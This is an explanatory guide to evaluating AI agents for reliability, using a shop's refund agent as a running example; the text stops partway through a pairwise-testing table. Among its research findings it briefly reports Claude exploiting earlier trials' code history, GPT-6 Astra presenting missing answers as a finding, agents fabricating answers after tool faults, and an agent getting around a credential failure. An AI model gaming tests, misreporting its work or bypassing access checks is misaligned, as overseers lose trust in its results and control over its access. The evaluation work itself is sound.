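Even widely used benchmarks contain many errors. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks. People and models had reviewed the tasks extensively before release. The most common fault was a mismatch between the instructions and the grader. One grader required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instructions did not mention this. In other tasks, software or websites had changed since the release, or the time and memory limits were too tight.

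The team released the repaired tasks as Terminal-Bench 2.1 and ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking. These results are more reassuring for someone choosing between agents than for a company that needs to know whether its agent fails too often.

Other benchmarks have fared differently:

- **τ-bench, airline tasks.** Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks, leaving out those with wrong answer keys, unclear instructions or similar faults. *SABER* (2025) instead released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified.
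- **SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.** OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI stopped using it.
- **SWE-Bench Pro, designed as an improvement on it.** OpenAI found serious faults in about 30% of the 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.
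- **Five benchmarks for agents that operate a computer.** Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs marked as failures and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. In 10.7% the grader had rejected a valid solution, and in 4.7% the task was broken. Their audit offers design advice rather than repaired tasks.

A single test can also have several faults. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. One of the benchmark's graders rejected "96.12" because the answer key listed "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed such faults and ran the model in less restrictive software, so grading accounts for only part of the gain.

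Most of these audits started from failures, so they mainly found graders that were too strict. Wrong passes get less attention because nobody complains about a good score. *Veritas* looked for both kinds of error in Agents' Last Exam and found that the graders for 27 of 82 tasks either accepted wrong work or rejected correct work. For a refund agent, wrong passes are more dangerous because the failures they hide will reach customers.

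### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Suppose the shop uses a model judge to find trials in which the agent promised a customer something the policy does not contain. Let p be the true share of such trials. The judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity, c, is the share of good trials that it passes. The judge will then report a failure rate of

observed rate = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)

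If an agent fails 1% of its trials, 1,000 trials contain 10 real failures. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 9 of them, along with about 20 of the 990 good trials. The reported failure rate is therefore 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and about 69% of the flags are false.

If the shop knows s and c, it can work backwards. With q as the observed rate,

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

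Epidemiologists correct for imperfect medical tests in the same way. When failures are rare, though, a small error in the specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. If the specificity were 97.5% instead of 98%, the same observed rate would imply a true rate of 0.4% instead of 1%. Measuring specificity that precisely takes a lot of work. If people checked 200 good trials and found that the judge had wrongly flagged four, the specificity could still be anywhere from about 95% to 99%. For rare failures, the shop would do better to have someone read all 29 flagged trials. This removes the false alarms, though it does not recover the failure that the judge missed.

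### Calibrating judges against people

To estimate s and c, the tester has people label a sample of trials without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compares their labels with those verdicts. Dong and colleagues had two groups of people label the same runs independently. This was justified because their two model judges, given the same instructions, disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in 74 of 150 runs. People also disagree, and the rubric may be the cause. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

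A random sample measures sensitivity poorly when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1%, 200 trials contain about two failures. The shop can add trials with planted failures, although these may be easier to spot than real ones.

The share of a judge's flags that are correct depends partly on how common failures are, and it doesn't measure how many failures the judge misses. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that their judge had flagged as hiding a violation and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, but that figure partly reflects how common violations were among those models. With the sensitivity and specificity above, 98% of a judge's flags would be correct if half of all trials were failures, but only 31% would be correct if 1% were. The shop can't assume that the flags of a judge tested on a bad agent will be as reliable on a good one. It should also repeat the calibration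 whenever it changes the judge's model or rubric.

### Why testers must read trajectories

Calibrating the judge against people does not reveal a broken task, because both may be applying the same faulty rubric. Anthropic does not accept a score until someone has read some of the trajectories. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a failed run to the task if the prompt, the files and standard knowledge of the field did not together give the agent everything it needed to pass, even if the agent also made mistakes.

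The best tasks to check first are those that agents fail in every trial, since Anthropic finds that with strong models this usually means the task is broken. Some faults reward the wrong behaviour. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had tasks that told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it.

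Models can help review tests but can't yet replace human reviewers. Buchanan and colleagues had models look for faulty Terminal-Bench tasks. Only 57% of the tasks the models flagged were eventually repaired, and the models missed 29% of the repaired tasks.

Testers should read passing runs as well. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the code history left by earlier trials. Cao and colleagues found that τ-bench's simulated customers sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the action never happened and the trial could pass by accident. The shop's test of its 30-day limit could also pass by accident if the simulated customer left just before the agent issued a refund it should have refused.

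## Normal scenarios: measuring whether the agent does its ordinary work reliably

Once the shop has an environment and graders, it can measure how often the agent handles ordinary requests correctly. The result depends heavily on which requests the shop tests. For example, an agent that handles small refunds well and large ones badly will score higher when more of the test requests are for small refunds.

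### Building a representative set

The operational profile, which John Musa developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories, is a standard tool in software reliability engineering for measuring how reliably a system does its ordinary work. It lists what users do with the system and how often they do each thing. If the test cases follow the profile, the failure rate in testing estimates the rate users will experience.

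For the refund agent, the shop could take 1,000 refund emails from the past year and have its support staff sort them by type. The emails should cover the whole year, since returns probably peak after Christmas. The shop then tests 100 cases of each type. The numbers here are invented:

| Type of email | Share of emails | Right action | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid request, $100 or less | 55% | Refund | 98% |
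| Valid request, above $100 | 12% | Get approval, then refund | 80% |
| Question about a refund already paid | 13% | Reply only | 96% |
| Item delivered more than 30 days ago | 10% | Decline | 94% |
| Request from an address not on the order | 6% | Ask the customer to write from the right address | 90% |
| Thanks, delivery questions and so on | 4% | Reply if needed | 99% |

Weighting each type's pass rate by its share gives an expected success rate of 94.7%. A plain average of the six pass rates would be lower, at 92.8%, because it gives a thank-you note the same weight as the most common request.

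If the shop had drawn its 600 cases in proportion to use, only 24 would have been in the last group. Testing equal numbers and weighting them afterwards gives better information about the less common types. It also shows that requests above $100 cause nearly half of the expected failures, though they are only 12% of emails.

Within each type, the shop should choose emails at random, because people who pick examples by hand tend to pick clear ones, and real users are often unclear. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, and used GPT-5.4 to classify the user's behavior. In 22.6% of them, the user did something unhelpful, most often leaving out necessary information. A shop's customers may behave differently, but many ordinary emails will be less clear than the ones a tester would invent.

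The same study shows how much the mix of users can affect a score. Its benchmark, RUT-Bench, has 234 tasks, each in seven versions, one with an ideal user and six with different kinds of difficult user. Difficult users therefore make up about 86% of the test. GPT-5.4, the best of the 19 models tested, scored 37.3% overall and 44.0% with ideal users. If difficult users made up 22.6% of the test, as in the logs, its overall score would be about 42%. Oversampling difficult users is a good way to find weaknesses, but the overall score then doesn't estimate ordinary performance.

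Old case records show what the staff did, which isn't always what the policy requires. For example, a kind employee may have refunded a regular customer on day 33. The shop should take the customer's request from the record but work out the right answer from the policy.

### When the agent has no history

A new agent has no logs, but it often takes over work that people already do. In that case, the shop can build the profile from those people's case records. It can also replay their past conversations, although the person who answered influenced how each one went.

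Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, along with the checks developers already do by hand. It argues that a small set is enough early on because each change to the agent tends to have a large, obvious effect. This is good advice for finding bugs, but a set made from failures contains too many hard cases to estimate the agent's success rate on ordinary work.

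If the service is entirely new, the tester has to interview the people who will use it or who do similar work elsewhere. They will probably be unsure how common each type of request is, so it helps to ask for a range. Suppose the shop's staff think that between 5% and 25% of requests will be above $100. With the pass rates in the table, and the other types keeping their relative shares, the expected success rate is between 92.6% and 95.9%. That is precise enough for the shop until it has real records. If the range were much wider, the shop would need a better estimate of the mix before it could say much about the agent's reliability.

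### Cases where the agent should not act

The agent should not issue a refund for four of the six email types in the table, which together make up a third of all emails. A test set made only of valid refund requests would not reveal that an agent pays everyone who writes in. It could also lead developers to build such an agent, since any change that made the agent more likely to pay would raise its score.

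Anthropic had this problem with web search in its Claude app. Testing only whether the model searched when it should might have produced a model that searched for almost everything. The team therefore tested the model on both questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. The team revised both the prompts and the tests many times to get the balance right.

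Red Hat gives an even simpler example. After an update, an agent starts running a web search whenever somebody greets it. The test sends "Hello" and passes only if the agent calls no tools.

If a customer asks about a refund that the shop paid last week, the agent should find it, tell the customer the date and issue no new refund. The grader has to check the reply as well as the refund records, because an agent that crashed on startup would also leave the records unchanged. An agent that never issued a refund could pass at most 33% of a test set that followed the shop's profile, even if its replies were good.

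### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

The success rate is the share of trials that pass. Two other measures describe what happens when the agent tries the same task k times. If it succeeds with probability p each time, independently,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. With ten trials, its pass@10 is almost 100% and its pass^10 is below 6%.

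Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. For a set of tasks, the tester should calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Raising the overall success rate to the power k gives the wrong answer when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose agent A succeeds 75% of the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Both have an overall success rate of 75%, but A's pass^3 is 42% and B's is 75%.

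A tester doesn't know p and has to estimate it from a limited number of trials. If the agent passes c of n trials of a task, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial passed:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. With 8 passes in 10 trials, the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Cubing the 80% pass rate would give 51%, but that method overestimates pass^3 on average.

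Pass@k suits products that need only one good attempt and have a reliable way to recognise it. For example, a coding agent can propose five fixes, and the developer can keep one that passes the project's tests. The refund agent can't choose among several attempts this way, because each one would issue a payment. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents like this, because customers expect them to work every time.

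However, pass^k shows how an agent's failures are spread across tasks, not how many customers get bad service. Each customer normally gets one trial, so agents A and B would let down the same number of people. B's failures are all on the same tasks, so the shop could send those tasks to its staff and let B handle the rest. A can fail on any task, which is harder to manage. The shop should therefore report the success rate and pass^k together.

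Sources don't always use these names consistently. Red Hat calls its method pass@k, but it runs a query eight times and requires the share of successes to reach a threshold. With a threshold of 85%, for example, an agent has to succeed in at least seven of the eight runs. An agent with a true success rate of 75% would pass this test about 37% of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 90% would fail it about 19% of the time. Red Hat warns that results near the threshold will fluctuate and suggests initially setting the threshold 5–10% below the target.

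Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency separately from success. For each task they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate, then average over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if it passes half the time. An agent that always failed every task would also score 1, so the measure means little without the success rate.

### How many runs are enough

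To measure a success rate of around 95% to within 2 percentage points, a tester needs about 460 independent runs. Showing that a serious failure is rare takes many more. Suppose the shop wants to know how often the agent refunds the wrong customer, and this never happens in n trials. If the true rate were r, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of r that makes this probability 5%:

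(1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, an agent's failure rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 runs without a failure. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 runs with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure.

Running an agent thousands of times can be expensive. According to Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, running Claude Fable 5 on 100 web-browsing tasks cost $580.87. At that rate, 3,000 runs would cost about $17,400. An agent that reads one order and writes one email should be much cheaper to test.

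The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and repeats of the same task are not. If the agent opens the right order once, it will probably do so again, and the second run adds less information than a new task would. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they use a correction that works here too. For T tasks with m runs each, the number of independent runs they are worth is roughly

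T × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The correlation ρ is 0 if repeats are as informative as new tasks and 1 if every repeat of a task gives the same result. With 300 tasks, 10 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are as informative as 3,000/5.5, or about 545, independent runs. If none of them failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 180 rather than 1 in 1,000.

More repeats would hardly help. At this correlation, 300 tasks can never provide more information than 600 independent runs, however often the agent repeats them. To get the equivalent of 3,000 independent runs, the shop would need 1,650 tasks with 10 runs each, or 3,000 tasks with one run each. Repeats are necessary to measure consistency, but new tasks are better for showing that a failure is rare.

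A correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task is realistic. Princeton HAL ran each of its 26 corrected τ-bench airline tasks five times and reports a success rate of 83.1% and an outcome consistency of 0.77 for the leading agent. These results imply a correlation of about 0.5, so the 130 runs give about as much information as 43 independent ones. The margin of error on the success rate is therefore about 11 percentage points either way, and the next two agents, at 78.5% and 80.8%, may be just as good.

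The shop can't estimate the correlation for a failure it has never seen, so it has to borrow a figure from a similar test or assume the worst case, in which 300 tasks count as only 300 runs, however many times each is repeated. The tasks also have to differ in substance, because 300 emails about cracked kettles that differ only in the customer's name are close to one task. Trials can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent, and Anthropic gives the example of a test machine that is short of memory.

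### Current results on ordinary work

When τ-bench came out in 2024, GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, solved fewer than half of its customer-service tasks. GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. People still quote these figures, though they come from models long out of date.

Newer models score close to the maximum on part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In its telecom tasks, the agent helps a simulated customer fix a phone problem. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 in first place with 99.3%. A test with scores this high can still show that an agent has become worse, but it can't distinguish between the best agents.

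Yet the same model scored only 44.9% with ideal users on RUT-Bench, which also covers everyday services such as shopping and travel. The score is lower partly because Yang and colleagues pass a run only if the agent makes every essential tool call, in a permitted order, and leaves the right final state. The most common failure was calling tools in the wrong order, often because the agent changed a record without looking it up first. Some of those runs may still have ended with the right result. It is reasonable to require a refund agent to look up the purchase before paying, but the two scores measure different things.

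Princeton HAL's airline results, from early 2026, give a better idea of reliability over repeated runs. The leading agent's scores imply that it passed all five runs on 16 to 19 of the 26 tasks, so its pass^5 was roughly 62% to 73%, well below its success rate of 83.1%. Another agent had a success rate of only 32.1% but a consistency of 0.69, because it kept failing the same tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of model releases brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall score also counts things that matter less to the shop, such as whether the agent takes the same steps each time. But the pass^5 range suggests that inconsistent results were still a problem for the best agent on this test.

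Office work is harder for current agents. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Progress has been fast. Fable 5.1, which came out in September 2026, scored 31.4%, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*.

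AA-AnalystAgent tests agents with questions about real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts (its pass^5 score), according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average success rate on a single attempt is therefore between 62.5%, if it always fails the other questions, and about 91%, if every question is equally hard for it.

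Some published rankings rest on differences smaller than the margin of error. On APEX-Agents, a test of professional office work, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports 49.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, plus or minus 3.9 points, and 45.0% for Claude Fable 5, plus or minus 4.1. If the two results are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 5.7 points, larger than the 4.6-point gap. Comparing the two models task by task would be more precise.

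The research organisation Epoch AI tested agents on work that its own employees do regularly, such as data analysis, graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. But Epoch would have rejected or revised the result of every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models.

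In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including those two, and none met Epoch's standard. The results look so bleak partly because Epoch removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Even so, they show why partial credit is a poor guide to whether an agent can work alone.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen do better. Journal du Net reports that Fable 5.1 scored 72.9% on OSWorld 2.0 and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%. Fable 5 scored 80% in the web-browsing test that cost $580.87. That test uses live websites, so the tasks can change between models' runs.

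These scores can't replace the shop's own test, because they come from tests with different tools, policies and mixes of tasks. They are more useful for choosing which models to try first.

### What an average under expected use leaves out

A good normal set lets the shop estimate how often the agent will succeed if customers behave as the profile predicts. With 2,000 emails a week and a success rate of 94.7%, about 106 customers a week would get the wrong result. The shop can compare that with its staff's error rate and decide whether it has enough people to correct the mistakes.

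The estimate covers rare conditions poorly. Suppose one email in 10,000 arrives while the refund service is reporting success for payments that did not go through. A representative set of 3,000 emails has a 74% chance of containing no such email. Even if it contained one and the agent failed on it, the average would hardly change.

The estimate also becomes invalid when customers change what they ask for. If the shop recalls a $140 coffee machine, requests above $100 might rise from 12% of emails to 40%. With the pass rates in the table, the success rate would fall from 94.7% to about 90% without any change to the agent. The shop can calculate this in advance because it has a pass rate for each type of request, but it can't do so for a type missing from the profile, such as questions about a new subscription service.

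Hostile users don't follow the profile. A fraudster who finds a wording that gets an undeserved refund will keep using it, however rare it is among honest customers, so an agent could pass 99.9% of normal scenarios and still pay the fraudster every time.

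## Edge-case scenarios: testing rare, ambiguous and broken conditions

A test set that reflects ordinary use contains few rare conditions, so testers have to build those cases on purpose. The results show which conditions the agent can't handle, so the shop can improve the agent or send those emails to its staff.

### Where the difficulty lies

An edge case can be difficult because of the customer's request, the data, the tools or the session (the whole exchange from the first email to the last).

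| Source of difficulty | Refund case | Right response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request: ambiguous | The customer wants "the kettle" refunded but has bought two | Ask which one |
| Request: contradictory | The customer wants both a refund and a replacement for the same kettle | Ask which the customer prefers |
| Request: impossible | The customer wants the money on a different card | Decline, and hand over to staff if the original card is closed |
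| Data: missing | The order has no delivery date | Hand over to staff |
| Data: malformed | The order lists the kettle at $4,000 | Stop and hand over to staff |
| Data: at a policy limit | The refund is exactly $100 | Refund without approval, since the rule covers only amounts above $100 |
| Tools: timeout | The refund call gets no reply | Check the order before trying again, and hand over if the result is still unclear |
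| Tools: partial success | A refund for two items pays for only one | Refund only the other item |
| Tools: changed format | The refund tool now counts in cents and confirms a refund of $0.40 | Stop and tell staff |
| Session: very long | The software has shortened the history and dropped the amount that staff approved | Ask staff to confirm the amount |
| Session: interrupted | The agent's server restarts after the refund but before the email | Check the order, then send only the email |
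| Session: resumed | The customer answers a question three weeks later | Check the delivery date against today's date again |

The agent should ask when the customer knows the answer, hand the case to staff when only they can settle it, and stop when another step could do damage. The test has to make these responses possible, so the simulated customer's instructions must specify which kettle to return.

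An agent that handed every email to staff would never make a wrong payment, so each edge case should be paired with a nearly identical case that the agent should settle alone. The ambiguous request, for example, is paired with the same email from a customer who has bought only one kettle.

### Unclear and impossible requests

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured what happens when instructions leave something out. They wrote 48 computer tasks in seven versions, one complete and six with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. Five models each ran in four different agent programs, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs. With complete instructions the agents succeeded 76.5% of the time. The other versions did much worse:

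| What was unclear | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| The context, such as which data to use | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| The constraints on what the agent may do | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The 0% success rate without the constraints looks worse than it is. Agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks, but every finished run broke a rule that the instructions had left out, which is mainly a reason for the shop to write its rules down. Some of the other failures are also debatable, because agents that stopped to ask a question got no reply. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing, because agents seldom asked about them.

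Missing details are also the biggest problem in customer-service conversations. On the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 44.0% with ideal users to 24.8% when users left out necessary details, but only to 40.2% when users made contradictory demands. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that vague but harmless instructions led coding agents to guess, and so to act on the wrong target or go beyond what the user intended.

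Letting an agent ask questions helps some models a lot. In *LHAW* (2026), which removed information from long tasks, being able to ask questions raised GPT-5.2's score on coding problems by 22 points to 91%, counting a problem as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 79%. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levels off or falls as agents ask more questions, while the burden on the user grows. The shop should check that the agent asks which kettle the customer means, and also count how many questions it asks.

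In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle impossible requests. They took tasks that several models could solve and removed the tools that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed that about 94% of a sample were impossible. Nine models then had to decide, before starting, whether each task was feasible. On average, GPT-5.5 wrongly carried on in 23.5% of cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. On tasks from τ-bench, which are closest to the refund agent's work, this error rate ranged from 25.2% to 99.1%.

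A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this measure. GPT-OSS-120B, the model with the 25.2% result, also solved the fewest original τ-bench tasks, at 12.1%. The shop could run its own version of this test by removing the refund tool and checking whether the agent still tells customers that their money is on its way.

### Ways to find edge cases

Testers can invent edge cases one at a time, but several methods from ordinary software testing produce them more systematically.

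To test **boundary values**, the tester lists every numeric limit and writes a case just below it, one at it and one just above it. For the approval rule, these are refunds of $99.99, $100.00 and $100.01, and only the last needs approval. For the time limit, the kettle arrived 29, 30 or 31 days ago. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, generate such cases automatically from a company's rules. For each rule, their method produces at least one case where the agent should apply it and one where the agent should catch a violation, plus further cases on either side of any threshold. A program with a wrong comparison fails at the limit every time, but an agent may handle the $100.00 refund correctly nine times in ten, so each case needs several trials.

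In a **metamorphic test**, the tester changes a case in a way that should either leave the result the same or alter it in a known way, then runs both versions and compares the outcomes. If the customer writes in Spanish, mentions an unrelated holiday or puts the complaint before the order number, the refund should still be $40. Doubling the price should double the refund. The method works even if nobody has written down the right answer, but it misses errors that the agent makes in both versions.

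Results can differ by chance alone. If an agent passes a case 90% of the time, two runs of the identical email will produce one pass and one fail in 18% of pairs. The shop should therefore run both versions many times and compare their pass rates.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applied metamorphic changes to 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 96.9% of the time with the original wording. This fell to 88.1% when Gupta paraphrased the tasks and added distractions and corrections, and to 84.0% when 15–20% of tool calls also failed. GPT-4o did about equally well. Both models are long out of date, and 20 tasks are too few to measure the drop reliably, but the design is easy to copy.

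**Property-based tests** check a rule that must hold in every run, such as the cap on an item's total refunds. A program generates hundreds of random orders and emails, and the grader checks the rule after each run. When a run breaks the rule, the program simplifies the case step by step for as long as the failure persists. A failure on a five-item order with a long complaint might shrink to an order for two identical mugs, one of which the shop has already refunded. Each simplified version needs several trials because the agent may pass once by luck. An agent that never pays anyone also satisfies the refund cap, so the shop should add a rule that every valid request must end in a refund or a handover.

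**Past incidents.** The tester recreates the conditions of a real failure with invented names, writes down what the agent should have done, and confirms that the agent version that failed originally still fails the test. The case then becomes a regression test, which the team reruns after every change to check that what worked before still works.

The shop can also base tests on other companies' incidents. Tuan and Sanyal describe a Vietnamese bank whose agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a setting removed the accents from Vietnamese names. The shop could test whether its agent finds an order for "Nguyễn" when the customer signs as "Nguyen". The PocketOS deletion began with a credential mismatch, so the shop could also test whether its agent stops when the refund tool rejects its credentials, instead of looking for another way in.

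### Breaking the tools on purpose

Fault injection means making a tool fail deliberately to see how the agent reacts. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, describe a procedure that isolates the effect of a single fault:

1. Run the agent normally and save every tool response.
2. Run it again with the saved responses, but change one of them, for example by replacing an order record with an error message.
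3. Compare the two runs to find where the agent's behaviour diverges. Any new tool calls after that point go to the working tool.
4. Change the agent and repeat the run with the same fault to confirm that the fix works.

Researchers tested five agents, mostly built on small or older models, in 120 scenarios, a third of which were attacks. The best agent, built on DeepSeek, handled 39 of 40 tool errors, such as timeouts and refused permissions, but only 29 of 40 cases in which the tool returned outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data without reporting an error. Every agent did worst on such data. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10, but no fix helped much with outdated data.

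Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents notice faults. Six models, again not recent ones, ran 1,920 trials on 24 tasks. They treated an explicit error as a problem 91.3% of the time and a plausible wrong value 58.8% of the time. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms. Instructing the models to check each result made no difference. Larger models may not solve this soon, since *When Tools Fail* (2026) found that recovery from faults improves much more slowly with model size than ordinary task performance does.

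Kraishan also shows why a fault-injection test needs fault-free runs for comparison. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, only removing a tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. Without the baseline, the tester could easily have blamed timeouts for failures that were due to chance.

An agent that doesn't notice a fault may confidently give a false answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on 30 tasks that used real files and databases, with nine kinds of fault. In 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents reached the right answer 19% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact 6% to 26% of the time. Some of these failures, especially the smallest model's, would probably have happened without a fault.

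The rate of false answers depended more on the kind of fault than on the model. Agents gave false answers in 38.3% of runs where a tool was meant to return only part of the data, compared with 15.3% of runs where the system denied permission. In one case, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half the rows. The refund agent could make the same mistake if the order system left out an earlier refund, and would then pay the customer twice.

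Agents can also fail by ignoring an obvious error. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes a trial in which the customer wanted only the status of an order. The agent, running on Grok 4.6, asked for a PIN it did not need, and the simulated customer made one up. The system rejected that PIN all 18 times the agent submitted it, until the ten-minute limit ended the trial. The invented PIN was a fault in the test, but a good agent would still have stopped after a few rejections.

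A tester who compares two agents should expose both to the same faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does this with fixed random seeds. It sets the chance of a fault per step, so long tasks may look more fragile simply because they have more faults.

### Timeouts and interrupted sessions

The most expensive edge case for the refund agent is probably a refund call that times out. The agent sees the same thing whether or not the customer has the money, yet the right response differs. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tests agents on several versions of this problem. In refund terms, the main ones are:

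| What really happened | Right response |
| --- | --- |
| The service never made the refund | Check, then issue it |
| The service made the refund, but the reply got lost | Check, then do nothing more |
| The refund is still in progress | Repeat the request with its original key, or wait and hand over |

The key in the last row is an idempotency key, a reference that lets the service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. Without one, even a careful agent can check the order, see no refund because the first one is still in progress, and issue a second. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) adds that a completed change may not be visible at once. The paper's check therefore returns "done", "not done" or "unknown", and permits a retry only after "not done".

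Recent models still duplicate actions that complete late. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did this 65% of the time in the *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* tests, and GPT-6 Astra 25%. In 432 cases where an agent repeated the request with the original key, no duplicates occurred.

Liu and colleagues also ran what amounts to a metamorphic test. They gave the models a valid key, then displayed an invalid one under different labels. GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". The second label suggests that the key is meant for recovery, so the change was not entirely neutral. But the instructions explained which key was safe, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

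An interruption in the agent's own software causes a similar problem. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed such software at chosen moments, using saved model responses so that only the software differed. When a request arrived again after a crash, simple versions repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases. A version with full safeguards never did. It recorded each action before carrying it out, used idempotency keys, and compared its records with the target system after a restart. Without that comparison, it still repeated no actions, but in all 100 crashes that came just after an action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. The refund agent could not then reliably tell the customer whether the money was on its way. The version with full safeguards ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version.

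Two sessions can also interfere with each other. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) lists eight ways a process can go wrong even when every tool call succeeds, including separate runs that change the same record. If a customer writes twice, two copies of the refund agent might each see that the order hasn't been refunded and each pay $40. Tests that run only one session at a time can't reveal this error.

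### Covering every pair of conditions with nine tests

Some failures occur only when two difficult conditions coincide. Suppose the shop varies the price, the delivery date, the email and the behaviour of the refund tool, with three values for each, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Pairwise testing uses a smaller set in which every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor.

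Four factors form six pairs of factors, and each pair has nine combinations of values, so there are 54 combinations to cover. One test covers six of them. The minimum is therefore nine tests, and this set achieves it:

| Test | Price | Delivered | Customer's email | Refund tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $40 | Today | Clear | Works |
| 2 | $40 | 15 days ago | Doesn't say which of two orders | Times out without paying |
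| 3 | $40 | 30 days ago | Wants a refund and a replacement | Times out after paying |
| 4 | $100 | Today | Doesn't say which of two orders | Times out after paying |
| 5 | $100 | 15 days ago | Wants a refund and a replacement | Works |
| 6 | $100 | 30 days ago | Clear | Times out without paying |
| 7 | $140 | Today | Wants a refund and a replacement | Times out without paying |
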